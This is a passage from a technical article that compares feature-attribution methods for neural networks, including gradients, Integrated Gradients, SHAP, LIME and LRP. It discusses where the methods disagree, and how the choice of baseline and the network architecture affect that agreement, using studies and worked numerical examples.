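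The two film-review models were both 87.3% accurate on the same data. One was a shallow feed-forward network, on which all the methods coincided and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. The other was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and multiplies signals together in its gates. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT differed from Integrated Gradients. Because the data and accuracy were the same, the architecture is the remaining explanation for the change in agreement.

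The near-perfect correlations on the shallow network also don't have the problem that the mask scores have. If two methods' sums both correlate perfectly with the drops across all sets of a given size n, smaller than the full set, then one method's scores equal the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This doesn't follow when the correlations are imperfect, so two methods with the same curve may make different errors.

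Removing random single pixels also works poorly for large photographs, because losing a few of them hardly changes the output. Gevaert and colleagues propose a version of Sensitivity-n that uses image segments instead, which gave a clearer signal on large images. In tests on eight datasets, they found that common measures of attribution quality seem to capture different properties, and that results on one dataset did not necessarily carry over to another. Two methods that score similarly on one measure may therefore score very differently on another.

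### Do the methods pick the same features?

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of explanations directly. They first interviewed 25 data scientists to decide what counts as disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four considered the raw scores incomparable and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

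The researchers turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
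- Pairwise rank agreement checks, for each pair of chosen features, whether both explanations put the same one first.

The researchers used these measures to compare six methods on four datasets and eight predictive models, from logistic regression to deep image networks. The methods often disagreed across different kinds of models and data. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

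Measures of this kind may not reproduce the two groups, even when every attribution is exact. On the example network at (3, 1), the gradient is (1, 3). With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, 2.5) and the Shapley values are (2.5, 1.5). The top feature is x2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, but x1 for the Shapley values. Feature agreement with k = 1 is therefore 1 between Integrated Gradients and the gradient, and 0 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP both measure contributions.

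The similarity also depends on the feature values. If all features have the same absolute value, the gradient and the input times the gradient rank them identically by magnitude, and only the signs can differ. Some image data come close to this. Ancona and colleagues, for example, encoded the background of handwritten digits as −1 and the strokes as 1. On such images, a comparison that ignores signs would show almost no difference between the gradient and the product, even though they mean different things.

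Agreement may also depend on the model's training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanations part of the training objective, so that developers can control it. To the extent that this works, two methods can agree on one network and disagree on another with the same architecture, so we can't infer from their agreement whether they approximate the same quantity.

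### Three groups on a chaotic system

The clearest direct comparison is Higgs and colleagues' 2026 study of a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system. The system's state is three numbers, x, y and z. The network takes the current state and predicts the state a quarter of a time unit later. It explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Each method returns nine scores per state, one for each input-output pair.

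The comparison covered seven methods: the gradient, input times gradient, three versions of LRP, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values. Each method's scores from 500 states formed one list of 4,500 numbers, and the similarity of every two methods was measured as the correlation between their lists.

The system's equations are known, so reference scores can be computed without the network. One is the true gradient of the forecast with respect to the starting state. A second multiplies this gradient by the state, and a third averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, as Integrated Gradients does.

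The correlations formed three groups instead of two:

- the gradient, with the true gradient
- input times gradient and the LRP versions, with the gradient multiplied by the state
- Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values, with the averaged gradient

The gradient was almost uncorrelated with the second group, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. Dropping the signs of the attributions raised the correlations to as much as 0.35. Much of the difference between slopes and contributions is therefore in their signs, which many image studies discard.

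Within the second group, input times gradient had a correlation of 0.95 with both LRP-ε and a version that used the γ-rule, but only 0.68 with the version that used the α = 1, β = 0 rule. The illustrated versions apply these special rules in just one layer, so changing the rule in a single layer may be enough to make the results much less similar.

The researchers also compared the methods' scores with the references. The sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, leaving out the α = 1, β = 0 version, and 0.19 to 0.33 with the wrong one. The gap was smaller for agreement on signs, which was 0.90 to 1.00 with the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 with a wrong one. The references describe the physical system rather than the network, so low agreement can also mean that the network learned the wrong slopes. This happened most where its forecasts were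 best. Errors grow slowly in calm regions of the system, so a network can forecast well there even with poor slopes.

The reason the second and third groups differ is less clear. Integrated Gradients and SHAP used the mean state as the baseline. If the researchers multiplied the gradient by standardized values, zero is also the mean state, and only averaging the gradient can explain the split. If they used raw values, the baselines differ too. Their remark that z gets large scores near the top of its range, where it is furthest from zero, suggests they used raw values.

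The result for SHAP is easier to interpret. The Shapley values resembled Integrated Gradients rather than the gradient, as their formula predicts but contrary to the 2020 classification. Han and colleagues found the same division on two tabular datasets. The Lorenz study adds a network with a strongly nonlinear target, but it has only three inputs, and nobody has shown that the correlations would be as clear on photographs.

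### Tables with known answers

*AGOP-IxG*, also from 2026, tests five methods on artificial tables for which the true importance of each feature is known. One is the paper's own method, which filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input. The filter keeps the directions in which the gradients over the training data are consistently large.

Each of the three artificial tasks has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Five or six of the features matter, and the rest are noise. The paper trains a ReLU network with four hidden layers on each task and compares the sizes of the attribution scores with a reference. For the linear task, the reference is each weight times the feature's distance from its mean. For the other two tasks, it is the input times the gradient of the true class score. All the references are therefore products, and the comparison does not include the plain gradient.

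| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

These rank correlations look low partly because even a nearly perfect method could not reach 1. On the linear task, the reference gives all 15 noise features the same score, zero, while a network gives each of them a slightly different score. A method that ranked the five real features in the correct order, above all the noise features, would therefore score about 0.76. The highest possible score is lower on the nonlinear tasks, where each class depends on only two to four features.

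Integrated Gradients and input times gradient perform almost equally well on the nonlinear tasks. Both measure contributions from about the same baseline, because the features have a mean of zero. They differ slightly more on the linear task, which is surprising, since they give the same attributions on a linear model. But the network trained on that task is nonlinear, even though the data are linear apart from noise. It also had to learn to produce three class scores from noisy labels, and Integrated Gradients may have smoothed out some of the network's errors by averaging the gradient along a path.

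LIME is close to the best method on the linear task and last on the other two. The paper reports running tabular LIME with "continuous features". If this means the software did not use bins, LIME returned slopes, which are at a disadvantage against a reference made of products. On the linear task, LIME did best at finding the five real features, ranking 91.5% of them in its top five. Slopes can do this well because a feature with a large weight has a large slope whatever its value.

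On real data, the methods differ very little. For two tables, one on income and one on credit card defaults, the paper replaced the highest-ranked features with their means, retrained the network and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means that the ranking found more important features. The five methods scored between 0.3940 and 0.4005 on income and between 0.3743 and 0.3834 on credit.

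The paper concludes that all five identify comparably important features. This is reasonable if it means that the rankings are similarly useful, but the test doesn't show that they agree. When columns are redundant, removing different ones can reduce accuracy by the same amount. The test also averages scores over many rows before ranking the features, so it provides little evidence about a single prediction. Gevaert and colleagues object to such tests because the retrained network can use different features from the one being explained.

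### Group, baseline or architecture?

In the example network, we can change one thing at a time. The table compares two lists of scores by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and negative if they point in largely opposite directions.

| Comparison at (3, 1) | Scores | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and input times gradient | (1, 3) and (3, 3) | 0.89 |
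| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5) | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) and from (2, 2) | (1.5, 2.5) and (1, −3) | −0.65 |
| Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (3, 3) and (1.5, 2.5) | 0.97 |
| The same two methods without the bias | (3, 3) and (3, 3) | 1.00 |

The baseline makes by far the largest difference here. That is partly due to the particular numbers, but Mamalakis and colleagues found something similar in a 2023 climate study, described by Higgs and colleagues. They explained a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps, but changing the baseline changed where the scores were high. With a baseline of zero, they were high across the tropics and subtropics, and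 with the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, they were high over land and the mid-latitude oceans.

Architecture mainly affects how much methods that share a baseline differ. The shallow and recurrent film-review models show this, as do two results from earlier sections. The overlap between LIME and Integrated Gradients fell from 0.99 on a network with one hidden layer to 0.35 on Inception V3, and removing the biases from image networks made Integrated Gradients agree almost exactly with input times gradient. On transformers, input times gradient can perform far worse than LRP variants that are supposed to be related to it.

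Despite these complications, the division between slopes and contributions still holds, at least on tables and small networks with signed scores, but the 2020 paper's assignment of methods to groups does not. SHAP behaves like a contribution method in every direct comparison, VarGrad resembles neither group on the first mask, and LIME's group depends on its version. The question is still open for large image networks, because the 2020 paper compared methods with masks and with themselves, and Krishna and colleagues did not set out to test the two groups. An experiment that compared signed scores for every pair of methods, using the same baseline, on networks of increasing depth would settle this.
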